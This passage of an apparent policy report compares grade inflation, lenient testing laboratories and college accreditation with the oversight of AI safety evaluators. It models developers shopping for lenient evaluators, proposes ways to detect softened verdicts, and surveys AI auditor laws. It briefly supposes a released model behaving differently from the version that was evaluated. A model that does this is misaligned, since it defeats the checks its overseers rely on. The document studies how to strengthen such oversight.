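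Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others. The share of A's fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29 percent. Professors mostly gave B's instead and hardly increased their use of very low grades. But enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19 percent, and the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by about 30 percent. Advanced courses, which the rule did not cover, saw no immediate fall in enrolment, so the lower grades probably put students off. Grades fell about twice as much for Black students and for students with low test scores. The researchers think that generous marking had hidden these gaps, which matters if a college uses grades to decide who needs help.

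Princeton instead set a target for each department of no more than 35 percent A's. Its effects are harder to measure because it applied to every department, leaving no comparison group like Wellesley's scientists. In a 2014 statement quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, agreed with a committee that the numerical targets "were undermining our goals rather than advancing them". The faculty dropped them that year. Wellesley's cap did lower grades, but the faculty there also eventually voted to lift it, according to Claybaugh.

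In 1996 Cornell's faculty senate voted to publish the median grade in every course online and to print it on students' transcripts. A B− in a course where most people got a C+ would look better than a B+ in a course where most got an A, so students might be less afraid of strict courses. The medians went online within two years, but they were still missing from transcripts when *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) evaluated the policy. Students could therefore use the medians to find easy courses, but employers who saw only a transcript could not use them to discount the high grades those courses gave.

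In their earlier paper, Bar and Zussman found that a course's previous median grade had no detectable effect on enrolment before the medians were published. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher was associated with 14 to 18 percent higher enrolment in the main sample of courses. The effect was much weaker in a broader sample, so it probably did not extend to every kind of course. Students with high admission test scores were less drawn to leniently graded courses. Visits to the website listing the medians peaked around course registration, which suggests that students used it to choose courses.

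Cornell later added the medians to transcripts, then stopped after 15 years, according to NeuroDojo (2024), a researcher's blog. Telling instructors about one another's grades can also backfire. *Information and Inflation*, a study of Occidental College, found that after instructors began to receive campus averages, grades rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been below average than in other courses. Strict graders apparently saw that their grades were lower than their colleagues' and raised them.

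Harvard's faculty knew this history when they voted on grading in May 2026. By 458 votes to 201, they limited A's in each course to 20 percent of the students plus four, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. That allows six A's in a seminar of ten and 34 in a lecture course of 150. Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of letter grades. A-minuses are not limited, so grades may bunch there instead. The faculty also adopted a percentile ranking that will be used for honours and prizes but will not appear on transcripts. The cap starts in autumn 2027, and CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that the university will reassess it after three years.

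Grades had already begun to fall. In autumn 2025, after Claybaugh's report, A's dropped to 53.4 percent, according to an email from her that the student newspaper obtained and Fox News described. Wellesley's grades also dipped while its faculty were still debating the cap. Public attention evidently has some effect, but Yale's grades stayed high even though it circulated data on them in the hope of changing professors' habits.

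### Why accreditors did not stop it

Accreditors mainly check procedures, so a college can satisfy them while its professors give more A's every year. Claybaugh mentions accreditation only to say that Harvard's accreditation requires 12 hours of work for a four-credit course, and that most courses come close. An accreditor can count hours fairly easily, but it would have to reread essays to decide whether they deserved an A, and compare them with essays from ten years earlier to detect drift.

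Accreditors also have little basis for requiring a grade to mean the same thing at every college, because they judge each college against its own mission. Their volunteer reviewers usually come from colleges where grades have risen for the same reasons, so a high average may not seem odd to them.

Closer attention to results could make the problem worse. Students with better grades are more likely to graduate, partly because many colleges dismiss those whose average falls below a C. In a fuller analysis, *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) found that higher first-year grades accounted for 95 percent of the rise in graduation rates between its two national samples. Once the new federal rules require accreditors to look at completion rates, a college in trouble could improve its rate by teaching better or by failing fewer students, and the rate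 alone would not show which it had done. Results from a professional licensing exam are harder to manipulate because the college neither sets nor marks the exam.

### Laboratories and garages

This kind of leniency also occurs in measurement when customers choose who measures. Growers of legal cannabis usually pick the laboratory that tests their product, and flower with more THC, the main intoxicating compound, tends to sell for a higher price. In the *Journal of Cannabis Research*, Zoorob (2021) examined results from Nevada and Washington and found a sudden jump in the number of products reported at just over 20 percent THC. Natural variation between plants would not cause a jump at a round number, but sellers have a reason to want results just above one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat produced a similar pattern, with readings bunched just below the legal limit.

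For *Uncomfortably high*, Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023) bought cannabis from shops in Colorado and tested it themselves. About 70 percent of the 23 samples contained at least 15 percent less THC than labeled. The sample was small, and THC breaks down in storage, so dishonest testing may not explain every gap. Still, honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, and these labels overwhelmingly overstated THC, which benefits the seller.

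Safety results can also drift in the customer's favour. In 2025 Massachusetts regulators suspended a cannabis laboratory, accusing it of failing to report thousands of positive tests for yeast and mould. Many states require cannabis laboratories to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, but a laboratory that can measure THC accurately may still report a higher number to keep a customer.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study was observational, so these garages may have differed in other ways. But the risk of losing customers gives garages a plausible motive for leniency, since an easy pass is one of the few things they can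 offer where rules limit price competition.

### The arithmetic of evaluator shopping

*Evaluator shopping* means choosing an evaluator because it is likely to be lenient. It can also succeed by luck, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an AI system is unsafe and each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If the developer tries all five and their errors are independent, the chance that all five fail the system is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The developer has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and can publish only that result.

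The evaluators' errors will probably be correlated, because many evaluators use similar tests and may overlook the same dangers. The table shows how that changes the odds. In the middle row, all five evaluators give the same verdict in half of cases and judge independently in the rest.

| Evaluators' errors | At least one passes the unsafe system | All five pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.03% |
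| Identical half the time | 44% | 10% |
| Always identical | 20% | 20% |

When evaluators are similar, developers gain less by shopping for a favourable verdict, but agreement between evaluators is also weaker evidence that the verdict is right. If five evaluators always make the same mistakes, the other four opinions add nothing to the first. Varied evaluators may catch what others miss, but they also give developers more to gain from shopping, so a regulator that wants variety has to stop developers from picking the most favourable verdict.

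The average error rate can also hide one very lenient firm. If one evaluator passes everything and the other four never pass an unsafe system, the average is still 20 percent. A developer that knows the market will go to the lenient evaluator and get an unsafe system passed every time.

Mandatory disclosure of every engagement would not change the 67 percent chance that an unsafe system passes at least one of five evaluations, but it would help buyers interpret a pass. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each evaluator passes 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If developers can use only one evaluator, about 82 percent of the systems that pass are safe. If they can try five and hide the failures, that drops to about 60 percent. With disclosure, a buyer could see that a system failed its first evaluation and passed its second, and calculate that it has only a 36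 percent chance of being safe, assuming that the developer fixed nothing in between and the evaluators' errors were independent.

Disclosure would work only if the developer had to register each engagement before anyone knew the result. Otherwise it could cancel a contract when the early signs were bad and call the work a consultation. Disclosure would also do little about a developer that goes straight to a lenient firm, since its record would show one evaluation and one pass. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would address that case because the developer would no longer choose its evaluator.

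### Telling safer models from softer verdicts

No study appears to have documented rising leniency among AI evaluators. This is a prediction based on their incentives and on what happened in other fields. Evaluators have issued few comparable verdicts, and many contracts are confidential, so leniency may be rising undetected or not rising at all. It would be easier to start keeping the necessary records now than to reconstruct them later.

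Suppose an evaluator passes 60 percent of models one year and 80 percent three years later. Developers may have made their models safer, or the test may have become less informative because its questions leaked into training data. The evaluator may also have lowered its pass mark, or developers of weak models may have gone elsewhere. A fixed reference model would help distinguish these explanations, much as the repeated science exams did for Denning and colleagues. The evaluator would keep an unaltered copy of an old model and test it with the current procedure every year. It would also write some new questions and use the old model to check that they were as hard as the originals.

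| Cause of the higher pass rate | Old model under the current procedure | New models on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safer models | Same verdict as before | Do as well as on the old questions |
| Worn-out test | Same verdict as before | Do worse than on the old questions |
| Softer pass mark | Better verdict than before | Do as well as on the old questions |
| Weak models went elsewhere | Same verdict as before | Do as well as on the old questions |

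The first and last rows look the same, so the evaluator would also need to know which developers had left and where they went. Comparing results on old and fresh questions works like Chirikov's comparison of homework with supervised exams. Both separate real ability from good results on material that someone could prepare for.

A reference model's verdict could stay the same even if the pass mark has softened, because evaluators get better at drawing out what a model can do, and an old model may therefore look more dangerous than it did at first. To separate the two effects, a second team could apply today's pass mark to the stored results of earlier tests without seeing the original verdicts. Models whose files anyone can download would make good references, because no developer could alter or withdraw them. But an evaluator that recognised one might treat it more strictly than a paying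 client's model.

An accreditor could also publish each evaluator's pass rate. A rate far above the others would be a reason to look closer, though it might only mean that the evaluator's clients build safer systems. Cornell's experience suggests that developers would use the list to find the easiest evaluator, and Occidental's suggests that strict evaluators might relax once they saw they were unusually strict. It would be safer to publish how each evaluator judged the same set of reference models, since differences in clients could not explain those results. Developers could still use those results to shop for a lenient evaluator, so it would be best to publish them only where someone else assigns the evaluator.

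A cap like Harvard's would not suit safety verdicts. A college can sensibly reserve A's for its best students, but if every model submitted in a year is dangerous, the least dangerous fifth should still fail.

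## What gives an evaluator's verdict authority, and who can take it away?

An evaluator with sound methods and a pass mark it never lowers can still achieve nothing if developers refuse it access or nobody acts on its reports. Its authority, or *standing*, has three parts. *Legal effect* is the consequence the law attaches to a verdict, such as federal aid for an accredited college's students. A *right of access* lets an evaluator see what it must judge, even if the organisation under review would rather refuse. *Credibility* is other people's reasons to believe the verdict.

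An evaluator can have formal authority, access or credibility without the other two. Corinthian's collapse had given outsiders good reason to doubt ACICS's judgement, but ACICS's approval still gave colleges access to federal aid until the Education Department ended its recognition in 2016. A consultant may have a contractual right to see all of a developer's systems, but her findings bind nobody and outsiders never hear of them. A university researcher who tests a chatbot through its public website may have only credibility.

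A government can end a verdict's legal effect by withdrawing recognition. A developer can end an evaluator's access by not renewing its contract, but nobody can order the public to start or stop believing an evaluator.

### Why losing accreditation can close a college

Imagine a college with 1,000 students who each pay $15,000 a year, 700 of them with federal grants and loans. If the college loses its accreditation and those 700 leave, its income falls from $15 million to $4.5 million, while its rent stays the same. Some of the other 300 will probably leave too, since employers may think less of the degree.

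In *Professional Massage Training Center, Inc. v. Accreditation Alliance* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered what accreditors owe colleges in this position. The case involved a massage therapy school in Springfield, Missouri, and its accreditor, ACCSC, which accredited nearly 750 career schools. When the school applied for renewal in 2010, a visiting team listed 13 areas where it fell short, and the school later acknowledged that eight of its 16 administrative employees had worked there for less than a year. ACCSC put the school on probation twice, sent a second team and extended several deadlines. In 2012 its commissioners voted 12–0 against renewal, and an appeals panel agreed. The decision became final on 11 July, and the Education Department began withholding student aid 16 days later.

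The school sued, and after a four-day trial a judge found that ACCSC's standards were unclear and that bias had influenced its decision. He awarded the school about $429,000 and ordered ACCSC to reaccredit it. The Fourth Circuit overturned both the award and the order.

Accreditors are private bodies, so constitutional due process requirements do not bind them. But the court held that they have a common-law duty to adopt fair and impartial rules and follow them, because Congress lets their decisions control access to public money. It found that ACCSC had met this duty by giving the school written findings, repeated chances to respond, reasons for its decision and an appeal.

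A judge who reviews an accreditor's decision asks only whether it was arbitrary or unreasonable and whether substantial evidence supports it. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion, even if another would not. If ten competent experts would split six to four over a school, a court should uphold the accreditor whichever side it took. The trial judge had instead made up his own mind about the school.

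The Fourth Circuit deferred to the accreditor, ACCSC, mainly because judges know less about education than accreditors do. It also defended ACCSC's vague standards. The trial judge could not see how a school would know what counted as a "sufficient" number of managers, but the appeals court thought a fixed number for 750 very different schools would be worse.

An accreditor's victory in court is therefore weak evidence that its verdict was right. The court also saw expertise in some arrangements that look like conflicts of interest. Owners and executives of accredited schools held nine of the commission's 13 seats, and the person who led the first visit was a director of a company that ran for-profit career schools. The same court later kept the deferential standard in a case about a beauty school, *Wards Corner Beauty Academy v. National Accrediting Commission* (Justia, 2019). The school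 alleged that a commissioner had a financial interest in the outcome, but the court considered that interest too speculative.

A court that defers to an accreditor can still hold a hearing. In *Sojourner-Douglass College v. Middle States Association of Colleges and Schools*, the judge told both sides they could not reargue the accreditor's decision, but held a hearing anyway, partly because the college alleged racial bias.

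The 2015 ruling matters to certifiers as well as accreditors, according to Whiteford's *The 4th Circuit Reaffirms Judicial Deference to Accreditation Agencies* (2015). Whiteford, a law firm, represented accreditors in the case, so it had reason to read the ruling broadly. A private accreditor of AI evaluators could ask for similar deference, but the court relied partly on a statute about colleges, and other courts might not extend its reasoning. Under SB 813, California itself will designate AI auditors. Constitutional due process does bind a state, so an auditor that lost its designation could probably demand more from California than the massage school could from ACCSC.

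### Whoever recognises accreditors can use them

The federal government can pressure a college through the college's accreditor. Turner (2026) reports in *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* that Donald Trump pledged in a 2023 campaign speech to reclaim universities from the "radical left", with accreditation as the secret weapon.

In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told the Education Department to act against accreditors whose standards required unlawful discrimination in the name of diversity, and to end their recognition if necessary. The order also called for new accreditors and a focus on "intellectual diversity", according to ACE's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026).

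That June, the Department notified the Middle States Commission that Columbia University had violated civil rights law by failing to protect Jewish students from harassment, and therefore appeared not to meet the commission's standards. Middle States issued Columbia a warning within the month. In July the government sent a similar notice about Harvard to the New England Commission of Higher Education, which did not immediately sanction the university.

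Accreditors require colleges to obey the law, so it was reasonable for the Department to tell Middle States about a suspected violation at Columbia. But the Department also decides whether Middle States keeps its recognition, so Middle States couldn't easily treat the complaint like any other. We can't tell from the warning whether Middle States agreed with the Department or feared it.

The Department then rewrote its rules for recognition. ACE reports that in May 2026, 12 of the 14 main negotiators on a rulemaking committee supported a draft, while the representatives of students and veterans abstained. The Department published its proposal in August and the final rule at the end of October. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. ACE reported in May that higher education leaders expected significant legal challenges before that date.

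The Department of Education gave two kinds of reasons. It argued that many accreditors approve colleges whose students do badly. It also accused some accreditors of making colleges adopt "illegal and discriminatory ideology" and of intruding on states' authority over public universities. *Department of Education Releases New Accreditation Regulations* (Beltramini, 2026), a statement for a group of trustees and alumni, criticizes accreditation for having been a "closed loop" for decades.

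GAO's finding that accreditors were no more likely to punish the weakest colleges than the strongest supports the first argument. It doesn't support the second, because a regulator could require accreditors to pay more attention to graduation rates without mentioning ideology. *The good, the bad, and the vague*, by the free-speech group FIRE, gives the government some support on free speech. It says FIRE's own experience lends credence to claims that accreditors fail to enforce their standards for free expression, but it concludes that the rule strengthens speech protections in some places and "invites trouble in others".

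Critics expect the government to use the rule for political ends. *Trump's Accreditation Overhaul Finalized* (Blake, 2026) quotes Emily Merolli, a former Department lawyer, who wrote, "Accreditation just got a lot more political." Critics can also point to the speed of the process. The Department responded to more than 7,000 comments in just over a month, and the White House budget office accepted no meetings during its eight-day review. But the negotiators won concessions, and the private colleges' association considered their text a substantial improvement on the Department's first draft, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*.

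The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials interpret it. The proposal required accreditors' decisions to be neutral about viewpoints, except at accreditors with a religious mission, but it also required accreditors to review colleges' policies on intellectual diversity. Someone must then decide which views a biology or history department lacks. One existing accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities, has already planned a standard on intellectual diversity. In *AAUP Opposes Accreditor's Intellectual Diversity Proposal* (Quinn, 2026), the president of a professors' association objects that colleges should not have to prioritise pluralism "on settled scholarly questions". Spitalniak reports that the final rule also bars accreditors from enforcing "illegal" diversity requirements, as the Trump administration defines them. A later administration could use the same rule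 with different definitions.

### New accreditors

Colleges that dislike their accreditor can also start another. In June 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and six southern public university systems announced the Commission for Public Higher Education. Systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states say they will switch to it, according to Henderson's *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (2026). The College Fix's *Five colleges form new accreditor focused on ‘freedom of inquiry’* (2026) reports that five independent colleges have formed another accreditor, which emphasises freedom of inquiry.

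Universities created the Commission for Public Higher Education, just as colleges founded the older accreditors. The Commission is unusual because state governments control the universities that created it. A state that wanted to change what its universities teach could press them both as their owner and through their accreditor.

Only four new accreditors have gained the power to make colleges eligible for federal aid since 1999, according to The EDU Ledger's *US Education Department Moves to Open Accreditation Market to New Competitors*. The Department of Education has awarded nearly $15 million to support emerging accreditors and colleges that want to obtain or change accreditation. Under a new rule, an accreditor no longer needs two years of experience before it seeks recognition. It can instead show, for example, that it has standards, procedures and at least one applicant.

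More competition gives a college a way to escape an accreditor that treats it unfairly, but it also makes evaluator shopping easier. In its proposal, the Department says that when it loosened the rules in 2019, it recognised that colleges with weaker results "could find more lenient accrediting agencies". Few colleges switched, which is mildly reassuring, although they had fewer accreditors to choose from then.

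The rule also tries to separate accreditors from trade associations, which may want longer courses to keep newcomers out of a profession. Policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors but disagree about whether the rule will help, according to *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026).

### When ownership outweighs competence

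A government may also reject a laboratory that measures accurately. In the United States, most phones and other radio devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before sale. The FCC relies on tests from accredited laboratories that it recognises, many of them in China.

In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against recognising any laboratory, certifier or laboratory accreditor if a "prohibited entity" controls it or owns at least 10 percent of it. The term covers the governments of countries that the United States calls foreign adversaries, as well as companies on several national-security lists. When the rules took effect that September, the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

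The FCC could exclude these laboratories without showing that any of them had made a bad measurement. It was concerned that a hostile government could order a laboratory to overlook a hidden weakness in a device or hand over the device's design. A proficiency test could not rule that out, because a laboratory might measure accurately for years and cheat only when ordered to. But an ownership rule also excludes honest laboratories. When it adopted the rules, the FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75 percent of electronics, so a broader ban could cause long delays.

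An excluded laboratory can keep its accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditors elsewhere may keep treating its results as equivalent to their own, but those results no longer have legal effect in the American programme. Governments would have more reason to apply such rules to AI evaluators, who may see an unreleased model that can break into computer networks. Another country might therefore accept the competence of an evaluator accredited abroad but refuse it access to a model.

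### What a certifier owes the people a product harms

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the European Union. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP then collapsed, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

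TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants themselves. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000, replied that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone.

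In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to find out. The court added that certification was meant to protect patients, though national law would determine when they could claim damages.

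German judges rejected Schmitt's claim, but in a later case, in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015, and the country's highest court quashed the appeal ruling in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. Courts in the two countries thus reached different results on the same certifier's conduct under one European directive. European rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

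The Court of Justice's test would be useful for AI evaluation. Under that test, an evaluator might have no duty to search all of a developer's records. But if the released model gave different answers from the version the evaluator had tested, the evaluator would have to ask why, even if its contract covered only the version it received.

### Access, protection and liability for AI evaluators

Most AI evaluators have no right of access beyond what a developer grants them by contract. The main exception is in the EU, where the AI Act empowers the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks. The office can demand technical access, including to source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A developer that refuses access risks a fine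 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent evaluator gains this right of access only if the office appoints it. The British and American safety institutes have mostly relied on agreements with developers.

Researchers without an agreement may break a developer's terms of use by trying to make its model misbehave. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

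A *safe harbour* would promise to protect testers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first. It should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a developer that promised not to sue could still end a tester's research by closing their account. Testers should be able to appeal a suspension to someone outside the company.

Protecting evaluators from lawsuits by the people harmed is harder to justify. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that depend on following best practice and do not create a "liability gap". That gap would arise if a developer escaped a claim by pointing to a favourable audit and the auditor had immunity, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. SB 813 also raises the difficult question of how much weight the audit deserves as evidence.

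Unlimited liability might lead careful firms to refuse the work or charge more than clients could afford, leaving it to firms with few assets, which could go bankrupt rather than pay. For example, if an evaluator charges $500,000 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its carelessness will contribute to $1 billion of harm, its expected liability is $1 million, twice its fee. A compromise would make evaluators liable for negligence up to a fixed limit, require them to insure that amount, and leave the developer responsible for the rest.

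No court appears to have decided what an AI evaluator owes the public, but older American cases deal with seals of approval. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal the shoes carried. The publisher hadn't made or sold the shoes, but it had encouraged shoppers to rely on its judgement. An AI evaluator that lets a developer advertise its verdict might face the same argument.

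### Who is shut out

Even an evaluator with legal protection needs computers, data and a model to test. Adan and colleagues examined who controlled these in 12 African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it runs on, and find four combinations of the two.

| | Who designs the test? | Who controls the resources? | Example |
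|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's safety institute in joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or nobody | AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan speech-recognition project |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator runs the test | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

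Only two of the 12 projects reached what the researchers call high independence, and both controlled their resources as well as their design. One, Sunbird AI, had a grant. The other, a South African project, used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. No project that controlled only its design rose above partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

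More computing power would not solve every problem. For a study of fetal ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images while researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and did the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the African hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional support and authority to run it.

The researchers also compared the roles of ten safety institutes in three international testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model. There is no record that Canada ran one either, and Canada is a rich country, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The published documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

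The division of work may have affected the results. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring tools, and India was not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise. An inexpensive first step would be to let Kenya's institute rescore a random sample of the Kiswahili answers and publish every disagreement.

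## Which schemes now accredit or register AI evaluators?

In 2026 three American states passed laws about AI auditors, and members of Congress introduced a bill to license them nationally. Singapore has drawn up an accreditation programme for AI testers, the EU uses approved bodies to check some AI products before sale, and the UK government has decided to wait. No American state has yet assessed an auditor under its law. California's criteria for expert auditors are due by January 2028, when Illinois's first compulsory audits begin. California's register of auditors may not open until January 2029.

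### Expert auditors in California

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). It sets no date by which the agency must designate an IVO.

A firm that tests medical chatbots, for example, would apply by sending the agency evidence of its qualifications, a list of the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The agency must consider at least whether the firm can assess risks and explain its measurements, whether it has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses.

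The firm may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but neither payment nor the amount may depend on the result. For example, a contract may not pay $300,000 for a pass and $100,000 for a fail. A company could still pay $200,000 for an evaluation, receive an honest fail, and hire another firm the following year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, departures from proper standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The list doesn't include wrong verdicts. Repeatedly passing dangerous systems might cast doubt on an IVO's competence, but only if someone discovered that the systems were dangerous.

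Each year an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its methods, along with any changes to its funding, governance or original application. It need not report how many systems it assessed or how many passed, so they could not tell from these reports whether an IVO had approved everything or failed half its clients.

Developers will have a say in the criteria, because the agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know the systems well, and each has a reason to object to a rule that favours a rival. But they all gain from rules that are easy on everyone. The law lets the agency consult consumer groups and auditors but doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups.

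Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but doesn't settle the case. The wording refers to the standard, not to who applied it, so an audit by an undesignated firm might count for as much. The value of being designated an IVO will probably depend on how much weight buyers, insurers and juries give it.

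Early versions of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive to find a lenient certifier. When legislators dropped the presumption, they removed much of the reward for evaluator shopping, but also much of the reason to hire an evaluator at all.

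### A register for everyone else

A companion law covers all auditors who check compliance with state law, whether or not they are experts. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text and earlier drafts. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only measures how well a model can hack into computers would probably not have to register.

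To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the California laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It also submits its operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes these details and issues a number that the auditor must display in its advertising. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to check whether the auditor is competent, and the register must carry a prominent statement that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it. Buyers may still mistake the number for state approval.

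The rules on auditors' conduct are stronger. An auditor can't audit a system it helped to build. It must describe any important gaps in its evidence or access in its report, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency may investigate and may remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

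AB 1405 restricts job changes less than its earlier drafts did. Those drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can approach the company as soon as the audit ends. A waiting period would have reduced the temptation to hope for that job during the audit.

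Drafts also barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law keeps the 12-month period but applies the bar only to people whose old job gave them material responsibility for, or a material part in, what the audit covers. For example, a developer's former head of security would have to wait a year before auditing its security, but a former marketing employee would not, unless some other tie reasonably threatened the auditor's independence.

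Narrowing that second rule seems sensible in a field with so few qualified people. Dropping the waiting period altogether is harder to defend. Legislators could have kept a shorter one, perhaps six months, for people who lead an audit, without shutting many testers out of the job market.

The law treats qualified accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's own standards. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board, which knows how to investigate an accountant's conduct but may struggle to tell whether a test of an AI model was too easy.

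Registration may also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors split a cost of $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not.

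### Compulsory audits in Illinois

California is deciding who counts as an expert but does not require anyone to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, but does not establish who counts as an expert. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It is the first American law to impose such audits, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

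The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor without needing official approval, though the attorney general could presumably object afterwards. A consultancy might argue that hiring one suitable specialist for one project met the experience requirement.

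In return, the auditor gets a legal right that most AI evaluators lack. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying or even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies may find it hard to defend a finding later, and a second auditor would have little to re-examine.

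Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Fines for breaking the law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

Each developer must write its own safety framework, explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and another promises only to "review" such a model. Both could pass the audit, although the second has promised much less. College accreditors have the same problem when they judge each college against its own mission. But the law requires the auditor to assess internal controls in detail, which should expose a developer that hasn't put its framework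 into practice.

Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. A newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), describes the job as "a profession that does not exist". California's criteria might help Illinois developers find a competent firm, but the agency could publish them on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins.

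### Virginia's study

Virginia has not yet decided whether to have a scheme. HB 797, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a framework for IVOs and report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider whether licensing would be feasible and whether the state's information technology agency could run it.

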